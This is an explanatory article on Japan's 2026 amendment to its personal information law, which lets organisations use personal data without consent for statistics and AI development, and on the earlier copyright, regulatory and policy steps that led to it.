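# Japan's 2026 change to its personal information law: using personal data for AI training without consent

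## What the law required before 2026, and what changed

The Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI), which the Diet (Japan's parliament) first passed in 2003, is Japan's general privacy law and applies to businesses and public bodies. A 2026 amendment will let organisations share personal data, and collect sensitive information that is already public, without the consent of the people concerned, if they use it only to produce statistics or to develop AI that yields no information about individuals. The cabinet approved the bill on 7 April 2026, the Diet passed it on 10 July, and the government promulgated it on 17 July as Act No. 56, according to the law firm A&O Shearman, in *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026). The exemption is not yet in force but must take effect by 16 July 2028.

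The exemption can cover data that still includes people's names, because it restricts the result of the processing, not the records that go in. Nakazaki, in *Japan's APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses*, describes the new legal category, statistical processing, as deriving trends or characteristics, but not information about individuals, from large volumes of information, where the activity poses little risk to individuals' rights. A retailer could give a developer a purchase history that lists every shopper by name, and the developer could train a model on it to forecast umbrella sales by district, so long as nothing in the result concerns a particular shopper. Masayuki Watanabe, a lawyer at the firm Miyake who followed the bill through the Diet, writes in *令和８年改正個人情報保護法案 国会審議状況のご報告* (渡邉, 2026) that the biggest point of contention there was that the exemption covers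 even medical histories with names and addresses attached.

What the exemption removes is a set of consent rules, and those rules were narrower than people tend to expect.

### The APPI and its regulator

Article 1 of the *Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2003) sets out two aims: to protect individuals' rights and interests, and to give due weight to the usefulness of personal information, which "contributes to the creation of new industries", in the English version on Japanese Law Translation, the government's translation site. The 2026 amendment relies on the second aim, which was already in the Act. PwC Legal Japan notes in *Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information* that the Act also applies to foreign companies when they handle information about people in Japan while offering goods or services there, so it applies to an AI company in California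 with users in Osaka.

National agencies came under the law only in April 2022, and local authorities in April 2023, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), a practitioners' guide. Before then, separate statutes governed the agencies, and local authorities had their own varying ordinances. The public and private sectors still work on different principles. In the private sector, as the PPC's secretariat explained in *個人情報等の取扱いに関係する政策の企画立案・実施の考え方について* (2025), the law relies on companies to govern themselves and on individuals to monitor them, so individuals receive notice and in some situations have to agree. Public bodies work from their statutory functions, and consent plays a smaller part. The rules below are the private-sector ones, since those are what AI developers faced.

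The Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC, 個人情報保護委員会) is an independent body whose members decide collectively. The PPC's primer, *個人情報保護法の基本* (2022), stresses that Japanese administrative law gives commissions of this type a high degree of independence and political neutrality. The PPC issues binding Commission rules under the Act and publishes guidelines on how it interprets the law. It can demand reports, inspect premises and give guidance. It can also recommend that a company stop a violation and, if that fails, order it to stop.

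In practice, enforcement has mostly stopped at guidance. In one case that came to light in June 2024, insurance agents had passed policyholders' names, policy numbers and premiums to rival insurers without consent. The financial regulator issued a business improvement order in March 2025, and the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC) followed with administrative guidance a month later, according to Chambers. The PPC could not impose fines under the old law. It has a staff of about 240, and in the twenty years since the system began, the authorities issued only one emergency order, meaning an order without a prior recommendation. Both figures come from Katsuya Uga, an emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo, in an interview with the legal news site BUSINESS LAWYERS, *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026).

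### Four kinds of information

Which consent rule applied depended on how the Act classified the information.

| Term | Meaning | Example | Where a business needed consent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal information | Information about a living person that identifies them, alone or after easy matching with other information, or that contains certain identification codes | A signed letter of complaint | Use beyond the stated purpose (Article 18) |
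| Personal data | Personal information in a searchable database | An entry in a customer register | As above, and also sharing with a third party (Article 27) or sending abroad (Article 28) |
| Sensitive information | Personal information on race, creed, social status, medical history, criminal record or having been the victim of a crime, plus items that the cabinet adds by order | A named person's diagnosis | As above, and also acquiring it in the first place (Article 20(2)) |
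| Personally referable information | Information about a living person that does not identify them and is neither anonymised nor pseudonymised | A cookie ID, a browsing history | Sharing it when the provider expects the recipient to tie it to an identified person (Article 31) |

English translations of these terms vary. Japanese Law Translation uses "sensitive personal information" for the third term, while many lawyers use "special care-required personal information." Japanese Law Translation uses "information related to personal information" for the fourth.

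The fourth category dates from April 2022. Advertising-data platforms had been supplying browsing histories that they could not link to individuals themselves, knowing that the buyer could match them to named customers. The PPC objected, and under the resulting rule the supplier must first confirm that the buyer has the individuals' consent. A cookie ID can also fall into the first category without being transferred, for instance when a website can link it to the name on a customer's account, according to Chambers.

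### Where consent was needed, and where it was not

Even before 2026, a business did not need consent for ordinary collection of personal information or for in-house use within its stated purpose. Article 17 requires the business to specify, as far as it can, what it will use the information for. Under Article 21, it must notify the person of that purpose or publish it. If it collects the information from the person in writing, such as through a sign-up form, it must state the purpose beforehand. For example, a supermarket chain that tells its members it will use their purchase records to develop forecasting software can train the software on those records itself.

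Article 18 requires consent when a business wants to use personal information beyond the purpose it stated. The business may revise that purpose on its own, but only if the new purpose has an appreciable link to the old one. Unlike the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the APPI has no general requirement that every act of processing be supported by one of a list of legal grounds. Nakazaki notes that the issues that usually matter in Japan are the stated purpose, use beyond it, sharing with third parties and transfers overseas.

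Unlike other personal information, sensitive information generally requires the person's consent before a business can acquire it, under Article 20(2). The Act makes exceptions where another law provides for the acquisition, where a government body needs cooperation, and where the purpose is academic research. It also makes an exception where consent is hard to get and either life or property is at stake or public health specially requires the information. Another exception, which matters a great deal for AI, lets a business collect sensitive information that is already public, but only if the publisher was the person concerned, a government body, an academic institution, the news media or one of a few others listed.

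Article 27(1), the rule that most constrained the movement of data between companies, bars businesses from providing personal data to a third party without the person's prior consent. The exceptions resemble those for sensitive information. A business can also use an opt-out procedure, in which it notifies the PPC, tells people what it will share and stops if they object. It cannot use this procedure to share sensitive information or data that it received through an opt-out. According to Chambers, the PPC does not readily accept opt-out notifications unless seeking consent is impractical and the other exceptions are hard to use.

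Lawyers judge whether data is personal by whether the provider can identify the people in it. If a company deletes the names from a file before sending it but can still match each row to a customer in its own systems, the file remains personal data. The company therefore needs consent, even if the recipient could never identify anyone.

Article 28 requires a business to get people's separate consent to transfer their data to a recipient overseas. Before asking, the business must tell them about the foreign country's privacy regime and the recipient's safeguards. It does not need this consent if the PPC has recognised the country's protection as equivalent, as it has for the EU and the United Kingdom, or if the recipient has a system that meets the PPC's standards. If neither exception applies, Article 27 does not apply to the transfer, so the business cannot use the concession that article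 makes for domestic transfers to contractors.

Under Article 27(5), a company can send personal data without consent to a contractor that handles it on the company's behalf and within the company's purpose, because the contractor does not count as a third party. This exception is called entrustment, and the company must supervise the contractor. Typical uses are cloud hosting, payroll and data entry, but a company can also hire an AI firm to build a model for it from its own records. The contractor may not use the data for itself. The PPC's reform policy of January 2026, *個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しの制度改正方針*, reported that some contractors had done so anyway, going beyond the work their clients had given them, and that clients' supervision was often not working well.

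### Anonymised and pseudonymised information

The APPI already offered two ways of loosening these rules by altering the data, and each suits some projects.

Anonymised information is information that a business has processed so that nobody can identify a specific person from it or restore the original. The business can then share it without consent. It must follow the PPC's processing standards, publish the categories of information in the set, and tell the recipient that the data is anonymised, and it must not try to re-identify anyone. According to Chambers, people hoped this category would open the way to big data and new businesses.

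To anonymise data so that it cannot be restored, a business has to remove or blur whatever singles a person out, and those details are often what a model should learn from. By comparison, a special regime for medical data, promulgated in 2023, has its own pseudonymised category, which requires removing names and ID numbers but allows distinctive values and the names of rare diseases to stay. Anonymisation also prevents companies from linking their records. If two companies each anonymise their files properly, nobody can tell which rows in the two files belong to the same person.

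Pseudonymised information, a category introduced by the 2020 amendment, is data from which a business has deleted names and other identifiers, though someone with additional information could still identify the people in it. The business may freely change its purpose for using the data, which is useful for a company that wants to train a model on old records it collected for something else. The business is also exempt from the duties to report leaks and to answer individuals' requests for disclosure or deletion. But under Articles 41 and 42 it may not give pseudonymised information to a third party unless a law provides for it, even if the person consents. Contractors and declared joint users can still receive the information, but an outside developer working on its own account cannot.

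A third kind of output, statistical information, falls outside the Act. The PPC's guidelines treat tallies of features that several people share as not being about any individual, so a company may publish or sell its own statistics freely. The difficulty came earlier, in getting the raw records to whoever would do the counting or training.

### A web crawler

Suppose a language model developer uses a crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, and one of the pages is a woman's blog about living with diabetes. The developer may collect this information without her consent because she published it herself. Another page is a neighbourhood forum where someone else names her and mentions her diabetes. The listed exceptions do not cover that post, so the developer needs her consent before acquiring it.

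To comply, the developer would have to check each page before downloading it, find every passage that mentions an illness, a conviction or a religious belief, and establish whether the passage concerns an identifiable living person and who published it. Filtering the data afterwards reduces the harm, but both filtering and anonymising come too late for Article 20(2), which applies when the data is acquired. The developer cannot ask for consent in advance either, because it does not know whom the pages mention until it has collected them, and a name on a forum rarely comes with an address. In 2023, the PPC had already warned OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, about collecting sensitive information for training.

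Uga describes the problem similarly in the BUSINESS LAWYERS interview, saying that crawlers can hardly exclude sensitive information, that asking each person for consent is unrealistic, and that more conscientious companies hesitate more. That hesitation matters because a rule protects few people if only scrupulous developers obey it. However, the claim that companies behave this way is an expert's interpretation, and a survey of developers would be stronger evidence.

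### A pool of customer records

In the other case, three supermarket chains and a payment company want to train a model on their combined customer records, because none of them alone has enough data on how households spend. Watanabe (渡邉, 2026) writes in *統計データ作成サービスと個人情報保護法（修正版）* that services combining several companies' data in this way are spreading across industries, for market research and policy analysis as well as for AI training data. Rijo (2026) reports in *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data without consent* that the PPC's secretariat has also pointed to growing demand to analyse data across companies.

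Under the old law the four companies had several routes, all of them awkward:

- They could ask every customer for consent under Article 27(1). Millions of people would have to reply, including some who had moved or closed their accounts, and both sides would have to keep records of each transfer.
- They could entrust the records to an AI firm. But a contractor works on behalf of the client that sent the data. Once it merges one chain's records with another's to build something that all four will use, it is hard to maintain that it is still only doing the first chain's work.
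- They could declare joint use, another arrangement under Article 27(5), in which named partners share data after announcing what they share, who takes part, why, and who is responsible. This came closest. It suits a fixed group better than an open one, because Article 27(6) has a procedure for changing the purpose or the responsible party but none for adding partners or new types of data, and the purpose that each chain had originally stated to its customers still set the outer limit.
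- They could anonymise first, and lose the link between a household's groceries and its card payments, which was the reason for pooling.

Requiring consent can also bias the training data. People who respond to consent requests may differ from those who do not, in age or in how they shop, and a model trained only on data from those who respond would then describe the others poorly.

Each of the four companies could lawfully have computed statistics from its own customers' records and sent those statistics to the other three. But the companies needed every customer's consent to combine the records and compute something that none of them could compute alone. Articles 30-2 and 31-3 of the amended Act will remove that requirement for statistical processing.

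## Earlier Japanese rules on data for AI, 2018 to 2025

When a developer copies a web page to train a model, the authors, who may own copyright in the text, and the people it describes, whom the APPI protects, may both have a legal interest. Japan addressed copyright first, in 2018, when the Diet gave developers a broad right to copy works for analysis but left the APPI's consent rules unchanged. Those rules still applied when generative AI arrived, and in 2023 the PPC warned OpenAI about them. In 2025 the government considered whether to change them as part of a national AI policy.

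### The copyright exception

Copying a text into a computer to train a model counts as reproduction under Japan's Copyright Act, even if the copy never leaves the company, so a developer needs the copyright owner's permission or an exception. Japan enacted an exception for computer analysis in 2009. No other country had one at the time, according to Ueno (2024) in *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan*. The Diet rewrote the exception in 2018 as Article 30-4, which took effect on 1 January 2019 (Privacy World, 2024).

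Article 30-4 lets anyone use a work in any way, to the extent necessary, if the purpose is neither to enjoy the "thoughts or sentiments expressed" in it nor to let someone else enjoy them. A program that works out which words tend to follow which in ten thousand novels does not give anyone the novels to read, which is how people enjoy them. The article gives data analysis as an example of a permitted use, and defines it as extracting, comparing, classifying or otherwise statistically analysing the language, sounds, images or other elements of a large number of works.

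The exception is unusually broad, and Ueno, a law professor at Waseda University, has called Japan a paradise for machine learning. It covers companies as well as universities, and commercial products as well as research. Copyright owners cannot opt out, and developers don't need to have obtained the work lawfully. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a practitioners' guide, says the exception also covers annotating works and supplying a dataset of them to another company.

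Article 30-4 does not apply if the developer also wants people to enjoy the original expression, or if the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner". Both limits are hard to apply to generative AI, because developers train it by analysing existing works but then use it to produce text and pictures for people to enjoy.

In July 2023 an expert subcommittee began drafting guidance for the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright. The agency's Japan Copyright Office explains in *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan* that it wanted to address people's concerns without waiting for court precedents to build up. The public sent in 24,938 comments, and the subcommittee, which included Ueno, published its *General Understanding on AI and Copyright* on 15 March 2024.

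Under the guidance, the question of enjoyment depends on what the developer intended at the training stage. Someone who further trains an existing model on a set of illustrations so that it will output recognisable parts of them cannot rely on Article 30-4. Occasional output that overlaps with the training data does not normally show such an intention, but overlap that happens "remarkably frequently" may help to show one. The draft of December 2023 lacked the word "remarkably", and Ueno asked for a change to this passage because companies might have concluded that they would lose the exception unless they prevented frequent overlaps.

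Some lawyers reject this approach altogether, arguing that data analysis always qualifies because the article lists it as an example of use without enjoyment. Ueno finds the guidance understandable because a separate provision, Article 47-5, already covers services that analyse works and show small extracts with the results. If a developer plans from the start to output parts of the works, Article 47-5 and its conditions apply instead.

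The argument over unreasonable prejudice has centred on style. A developer could train a model on Studio Ghibli's films alone and use it to make large numbers of pictures that look like Ghibli's. The guidance follows the conventional view that copyright does not protect ideas or style, so those pictures infringe only if they copy specific expression. Some commentators argue that training aimed at a single creator could still damage that creator's future sales and so fall outside the exception.

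Copyright owners have a stronger case when they sell databases. Using a robots.txt file to tell crawlers to stay away from a site does not by itself take the site outside Article 30-4. But if a publisher sells its articles as a database for analysis and blocks crawlers to protect those sales, a developer who gets around the block may be causing unreasonable prejudice, according to Chambers.

The guidance does not bind the courts. The agency added a checklist on 31 July 2024 (K&L Gates, *Japanese Government Published Checklist and Guidance Related to AI and Copyrights*). A voluntary code followed in August 2026. AI companies that sign up to it disclose information about their training data and crawlers or explain why they cannot.

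The Yomiuri Shimbun newspaper group has sued Perplexity, a US company whose AI search engine answers questions by summarising web pages, and the Asahi Shimbun and the Nikkei have jointly sued it too. Both cases were still pending in September 2026, according to Chambers, which expects them to clarify what counts as unreasonable prejudice. The rulings may clarify less about training, because this kind of search engine fetches articles when a user asks a question. A court could decide the cases on what Perplexity retrieves and displays, without ruling on how anyone trains a model.

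### Why this did not help with personal information

Article 30-4 limits only what a copyright owner can object to. In the earlier example of the neighbourhood forum, one resident names another and mentions her diabetes. The resident who wrote the post owns any copyright in it, and Article 30-4 lets a developer copy it without the writer's permission. The developer still needed consent from the woman with diabetes, because her protection comes from Article 20(2) of the APPI and not from copyright.

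The 2018 copyright reform did not help the supermarket chains that wanted to pool their customer records. Article 30-4 lets one company give another a dataset of novels, but a plain list of purchases contains little or no creative expression, so copyright did not stop the chains from sharing their records. The APPI still required them to get their customers' consent first.

### The 2023 warning to OpenAI

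On 1 June 2023, six months after the launch of ChatGPT, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC) sent a warning to two OpenAI companies. It published a summary the next day in *生成AIサービスの利用に関する注意喚起等について* (2023). The PPC acted under Article 147 of the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, which lets it give guidance and advice, and the warning carried no penalty. Policy Research Institute's *The first administrative guidance to generative AI platform* (2023) describes the warning as the PPC's first such guidance to a generative AI platform.

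The main request restated Article 20(2): OpenAI was not to acquire sensitive information about anyone, whether or not they used ChatGPT, without their prior consent, unless one of the Act's exceptions applied. For data that OpenAI collected for machine learning, the PPC asked it to do four things:

- Take the necessary steps to keep sensitive information out of what it collects.
- Reduce any sensitive information that may have got in as far as possible, and as soon as possible after collection.
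- If it still finds sensitive information, delete it or make the person unidentifiable, as soon as possible and before processing the data into a training dataset.
- Stop collecting sensitive information from a particular site or third party if the person concerned or a body such as the PPC asks, unless it has a legitimate reason to refuse.

The PPC also asked OpenAI not to handle sensitive information in the prompts of users who had opted out of training, unless it had a legitimate reason. It told OpenAI to explain to both users and non-users, in Japanese, what it used their personal information for.

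The PPC did not prescribe any tools, but it is fairly clear what a developer using a web crawler would have had to do. It could leave out sites where sensitive information is common, such as patients' forums. It could then run software over the downloaded pages to find names that appear near illnesses, convictions or religious beliefs, and delete those passages or remove the names. It would assemble the training dataset only after that. It would also need a list of sites that people had asked it to avoid. This gave the people described on a website a say that its copyright owner lacked, since the owner cannot opt out of Article 30-4.

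Even a developer that did all this could not be sure of complying with the law, because deleting sensitive information afterwards does not undo an acquisition prohibited under Article 20(2). The PPC told OpenAI not to acquire sensitive information without consent, but also told it how to handle any that it did acquire. This looks like tolerance for developers that filtered promptly, but they had no provision in the Act to cite if someone complained. The PPC also gave no figure for how much sensitive information could remain.

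Watanabe, Koshida and colleagues (2026), in *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成AI*, similarly write that the warning stayed within the interpretation of the existing law, and that it remained unclear whether developers could lawfully collect sensitive information from public web pages. They add that nobody had settled whether a company that keeps a trained model thereby holds personal data. The PPC's four requests on machine learning did not address that question, because they all concerned data that had not yet gone into a model.

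The PPC also addressed AI companies' customers in a notice dated 2 June 2023. A business that enters personal data in a prompt without the person's consent may break the APPI if the data is then used for anything other than producing the answer. The PPC therefore told businesses to check that the AI provider would not train on what they entered.

### The AI Promotion Act

In May 2025 the Diet passed Japan's first general law on AI, known in English as the AI Promotion Act. The government had based the bill on an interim report that an expert panel issued that February, as a minister recounted in the AI Strategy Council's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). The Act came fully into force in September, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*.

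Most of the Act concerns promoting AI. Under the principles listed in the Cabinet Office's outline of the bill, Japan should keep its own ability to develop AI, make its AI industry more competitive, support the technology from basic research to everyday use, ensure that development and use are transparent and proper, and take a leading role in international cooperation. The Act sets out responsibilities for government, research bodies, businesses and the public, but as passed it had no penalties. Article 16 allows the government to investigate cases where improper development or use of AI has harmed people's rights, and then give the companies guidance or advice. In November 2026 the government was planning to add penalties, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

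The Act did not change which data a developer could use. It contains no rules on intellectual property, as Chambers points out, and it did not amend the APPI. It matters for the later change mostly because it created an AI Strategy Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs, and because Article 18 requires the government to adopt a basic plan for AI covering the work of every ministry.

### The AI Basic Plan and Takaichi's statement

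The headquarters approved the draft of the first plan unchanged on 19 December 2025, in a meeting that lasted ten minutes, according to the official record. The cabinet adopted the plan four days later.

The Government of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) sets the goal of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The government admits in the plan that people in Japan still make little use of AI at work or in daily life, and that investment is lower than even in some smaller economies. It counts high-quality data from industry, healthcare and research among Japan's strengths, and wants organisations to share more data with each other.

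Only one item in a long list of measures mentions the APPI. In it, the government undertook to examine the consent rules for "AI development, etc. which can be categorized as generating statistics" and ways to make organisations comply, and to aim to submit a bill to the Diet early. It assigned this work to the PPC alone.

So the government had publicly committed to revisiting consent, but only for AI development that counts as producing statistics, and it had not said which development counts. Two months later, in February 2026, the lawyer Itakura told a seminar that the boundary was still unknown and would probably depend on guidelines (Itakura 2026, *個人情報保護法第二次3年ごと見直しとデータ利活用関係法制の現状*).

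At the end of 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that the government would also amend the APPI, and the remark attracted a good deal of attention. Itakura explains that the media reported it because the amendment was already in the Basic Plan, so it was not a separate decision. At the headquarters meeting on 19 December, Takaichi said that "AI will dictate our national power", according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan* (2025). She gave seven instructions that day. The first was to make Gennai, the government's own generative AI tool, available to more than 100,000 officials from May 2026, as quoted in Digital Agency's *ガバメントAI（源内）の取組* (2026).

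### One policy or several?

From 2025 onwards, official documents support the view that these changes were part of a single strategy, in which Japan removed the legal obstacles to AI training one at a time, starting with copyright. The evidence for the earlier years is weak.

The Basic Plan is the clearest link to the 2026 change because it made amending the APPI part of the government's AI programme. The government's mid-2026 draft of the second Basic Plan again listed the consent exemption among its measures on data for AI, along with the administrative fine for misusing it. The PPC remained the only body responsible.

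Before that, the papers of the AI Strategy Council, the expert panel behind the AI Promotion Act, had included the PPC's warning to OpenAI and the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *生成AIに関する声明*, in which the regulators voiced concern that generative AI could harm privacy. The council therefore knew about the problem, but this does not show that anyone in government already planned to solve it by dropping the consent requirement.

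The 2026 amendment defines statistical processing as extracting information about the elements that make up a large volume of information, and classifying, comparing or otherwise analysing it, to find trends or characteristics. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act describes data analysis in nearly the same terms. The drafters of the amendment may well have borrowed from it, although both laws could contain stock legislative phrases. The amendment also requires that the result not be information about an individual, a condition that Article 30-4 does not have.

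The measures came from different parts of government. The copyright exception dates back to 2009 and belongs to the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is part of the education ministry. The Cabinet Office drafted the AI Promotion Act. The APPI amendment came out of the PPC's mandatory three-yearly review. The PPC had published its thinking on the main issues in March 2025, before the Diet passed the AI Promotion Act and nine months before the cabinet adopted the Basic Plan. The plan gave political backing to work that was already under way. Itakura also places the amendment within a separate programme of digital administrative reform, which treats it as a precondition for wider use of data of all kinds.

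The 2023 warning is the hardest step to explain as part of a single plan, because the position on collecting sensitive information has since reversed. In 2023 the PPC told OpenAI not to acquire such information without consent unless one of the existing exceptions applied. The 2026 amendment adds an exception for sensitive information that is already public, if the developer uses it only for statistical processing. 渡邉 argues that the warning and the amendment point in the same direction, because in both cases the authorities want developers to delete sensitive information, or make people unidentifiable, before training. That is a fair description, but it applies only to data developers already hold.

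## How the regulator's review produced the exemption, 2023 to January 2026

When the Diet amended the APPI in 2020, it required the government to review the law every three years. Each review must take account of international trends, new technology and new industries that use personal information, and the government must act on the result if it sees a need. The PPC quotes this provision, Article 10 of the amendment's supplementary provisions, in its slides *個人情報保護法のいわゆる３年ごと見直しについて* (2026). The amendment took full effect in April 2022, and the PPC started the review in November 2023.

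The government must review the law but does not have to change it. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, made this point to the PPC in July 2024 and asked it not to assume from the start that there would be a bill. Most people at the time expected a bill soon. The law firm Baker McKenzie reported that month that the aim was to amend the law in 2025, and 渡邉 and colleagues at the Miyake law firm expected promulgation that year if all went smoothly.

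### The interim summary of June 2024

The PPC heard from industry bodies and experts over the winter and spring, and published an interim summary on 27 June 2024. On the use of data without consent, the PPC followed the reasoning behind the Act's existing exceptions, which allow some uses, such as public health and academic research, because they benefit society. By that reasoning, a company could skip consent only if its project served the public, which would have been hard to show for an ordinary commercial use such as a retailer's sales forecasts.

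The public consultation ran until 29 July. The PPC received 2,448 comments from 1,731 respondents, of whom 1,659 were individuals (*「個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しに係る検討」の今後の検討の進め方について*, 2025). About 60 percent of the comments (1,486) concerned generative AI and the use of data without consent. The PPC counted the comments by subject, so the figures don't show how many people were for or against.

Business groups mostly asked the PPC to slow down. They also wanted it to settle the law's purpose before debating details. The electronics industry association JEITA warned that the companies that take privacy most seriously interpret new rules most strictly, and so take on more work than legislators intended. It said this had already happened with the duty to keep records of data transfers.

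### Going back to the purpose of consent

The PPC accepted that last request. On 16 October 2024 it adopted a paper of basic questions, which it later attached to its report on the hearings that followed, *「個人情報保護法のいわゆる３年ごと見直しの検討の充実に向けた視点」に関するヒアリングの概要について* (2024). The idea behind the exemption appears in this paper as a question. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The APPI relies on individuals to keep an eye on the companies that hold their data.
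2. The Act generally bars sharing with third parties because individuals can hardly keep watch once their data has gone to someone else.
3. Individuals need to keep watch when the use of their data could affect them.
4. If the recipient only wants general findings, such as statistics, the use should not affect any particular person. So the law may not need individuals to keep watch, and some other kind of rule could take the place of consent.

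The PPC noted a limit to this argument in the same paper. The argument holds if consent is a way to regulate companies' behavior, but some people regard control over their own data as a right, which they would still have even if exercising it made no difference.

The PPC's secretariat put these questions to 11 experts and 17 organisations between 21 November and 5 December 2024. The experts included the lawyer Ryoji Mori, the Keio University law professor Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, and Hiromitsu Takagi, a researcher at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. The secretariat summarised the answers by theme and didn't attribute them to individuals.

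The people the regulator heard largely agreed about consent as a tool for improving companies' practices. They thought individuals know too little, and have too little bargaining power, to improve a company's practices by watching it, and they did not think individuals had to be involved where a use has no direct effect on them. They disagreed about consent as a right. Some held that personal data belongs to the person, who may refuse any use of it. Others thought that social needs and the burden of asking everyone naturally limit such a right, but they agreed that companies skipping consent would need to be open about what they were doing, account for it, stick to limited purposes and assess the privacy impact.

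Most of those who discussed generative AI saw no need to involve individuals in training, because they took a model's parameters (the numbers that store what it learns) to contain no personal information. AI specialists added that removing a few people's data makes almost no difference to the model, but finding everything about one person in the training data is extremely hard, so they thought it more realistic to control what the model outputs. The specialists' argument is a reasonable one against letting people opt out of training, but it doesn't show that the parameters contain no personal information. Respondents questioned that assumption a few months later.

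### The exemption takes shape, January and February 2025

The PPC had previously asked whether a use of personal data benefited society. On 22 January 2025 it proposed also asking whether the use directly affected individuals' rights and interests. It suggested that, under this test, businesses might not need consent for AI development that can be classed as producing statistics. A business would no longer have to show that a use such as the retailer's umbrella forecast benefited the public.

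Two weeks later, on 5 February 2025, the PPC first set out the exemption as a concrete rule in its paper *個人情報保護法の制度的課題に対する考え方について*. It proposed to let businesses, without consent, share personal data with third parties and collect sensitive information that is already public, if they used it only to produce "statistical information, etc." The PPC reasoned that companies increasingly need to pool and analyse their data, and that findings that no longer correspond to any specific individual are unlikely to harm anyone's rights.

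The PPC wrote in a footnote that producing statistics includes AI development "that can be classified" as statistics production. It gave no examples and no test for which AI development qualifies.

In a second footnote the PPC listed what it expected to require in return:

- The provider and the recipient, or whoever collects public sensitive information, would publish certain details, such as their names and what statistics they plan to produce.
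- The provider and the recipient would agree in writing that the data is only for producing statistics.
- Recipients and collectors could not use the data for anything else or pass it on to a third party.

The PPC's claim of low risk applies to the finished statistics. Until those are produced, the recipient holds the original records, possibly with names, and could lose or sell them. The case for dropping consent therefore depends heavily on whether these conditions work. The PPC left much of their content to Commission rules, which it promised to write after listening carefully to the people affected.

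### The cabinet's data policy and the missed year

The PPC combined its February drafts into a paper on 5 March 2025, but no bill followed that year. When the ordinary session of the Diet opened in late January, the PPC was still setting out which issues to address, and the session ended in June. Officials had spent the autumn on hearings when they would otherwise have been drafting. The PPC also had no agreement on sanctions. An expert panel had finished in December 2024 by recording the arguments for and against administrative fines and group lawsuits, and business groups still strongly opposed both measures.

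The cabinet had also started work on broader data policy. In December 2024 its council on digital administrative and fiscal reform (デジタル行財政改革会議) set up a study group on the use of data in fields such as health, finance and industry. The PPC presented its plans there several times, beginning in January 2025. The PPC had raised the idea of the exemption in October, before the study group existed, but the group made the amendment part of a larger programme.

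On 13 June 2025 the cabinet adopted a basic policy on data use and several related plans, which the PPC quotes in its reform policy of January 2026. The cabinet planned to submit a bill on data use to the 2026 ordinary session of the Diet, and described the APPI amendment as supporting that bill. It wanted the PPC to reach an early conclusion on the amendment and submit a bill to enact it. In a separate regulatory reform plan, the cabinet listed consent for statistical uses among the questions to settle so that researchers and companies could make more use of medical data.

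The cabinet also insisted on changing the consent rules and the sanctions together. It reasoned that as data processing becomes more complex, people can see less of what happens to their data, so they will trust the system only if someone enforces the rules. But it did not want the sanctions to unduly discourage business. Linking the two changes made it harder to pass the exemption on its own while the argument over fines continued.

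One respondent to the PPC's consultation opposed linking the APPI to data policy, pointing out that the EU had passed new laws on data sharing without changing the position of the GDPR. The respondent argued that Japan should likewise settle the APPI first and fit its data policy around it, but the cabinet had the two developed in parallel.

It is unclear how much each of these causes contributed to the delay, but the disagreement over the law's purpose and sanctions is enough to explain why no bill was ready in early 2025. The PPC then aimed for 2026 because of the cabinet's programme.

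### The reform policy of 9 January 2026

The PPC settled its plans in the reform policy of 9 January 2026, two weeks after the cabinet adopted the AI Basic Plan. The policy covers the exemption in one sentence and two notes, and the PPC added some details in its 27 January slides for the cabinet's study group. The table compares these documents with the original proposal.

| Point | Paper of 5 February 2025 | Policy and slides of January 2026 |
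| --- | --- | --- |
| What no longer needs consent | Sharing personal data; collecting public sensitive information | The same. The slides add that sharing may go beyond the provider's original purpose, and that the recipient may obtain sensitive information this way |
| Permitted results | Statistical information; the heading refers to "general, general-purpose" findings with no link to specific individuals | Statistical information; the PPC no longer uses the phrase "general, general-purpose" in its proposal |
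| AI development | Included if it can be classified as producing statistics | The same words |
| Role of Commission rules | To set the detailed scope and what companies must publish | To limit the exemption to handling that the rules identify as unlikely to harm individuals; also to set what companies must publish |
| Publication and written agreement | Both expected | Not in the policy's text, but both in the slides |
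| Passing the data on | Banned for recipients and for collectors of public sensitive information | Still banned, except that collectors may pass it on under the exemption |
| Administrative fine | Not mentioned; the paper dealt with consent | For using the data for another purpose or passing it on in breach of the exemption |
| Public bodies | Existing exception for providing data for statistics extended in the same way | The same |

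The most important change was to the role of the Commission rules. In February 2025 the PPC said the rules would set out details. In January 2026 it expected to use them to decide which kinds of handling qualify at all. Producing statistics would no longer be enough, because the rules would also have to allow the handling.

The slides also widened the exemption in one respect. Under the February proposal, a company that had crawled the web for sensitive information could not have given it to anyone else. Under the January version, the company can supply the data to another developer, provided that developer also uses it only to produce statistics. A company that receives data from a provider still can't pass it on.

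### What respondents asked for, and what they got

Between the two versions, the PPC collected opinions from eight experts, including Takagi, Mori and Yamamoto, and 22 organisations. It published them in April 2025 as *「今後の検討の進め方」に対して寄せられた意見の概要*. The respondents listed at the front include Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, the AI Governance Association, the Japan Deep Learning Association, several consumer groups, the Japan Federation of Bar Associations and the national associations of doctors, dentists and pharmacists. The PPC did not mark who had made which point, so readers cannot safely credit any argument in the document to Takagi, Mori or Yamamoto. It also printed no replies, and instead responded through the choices it made in January 2026.

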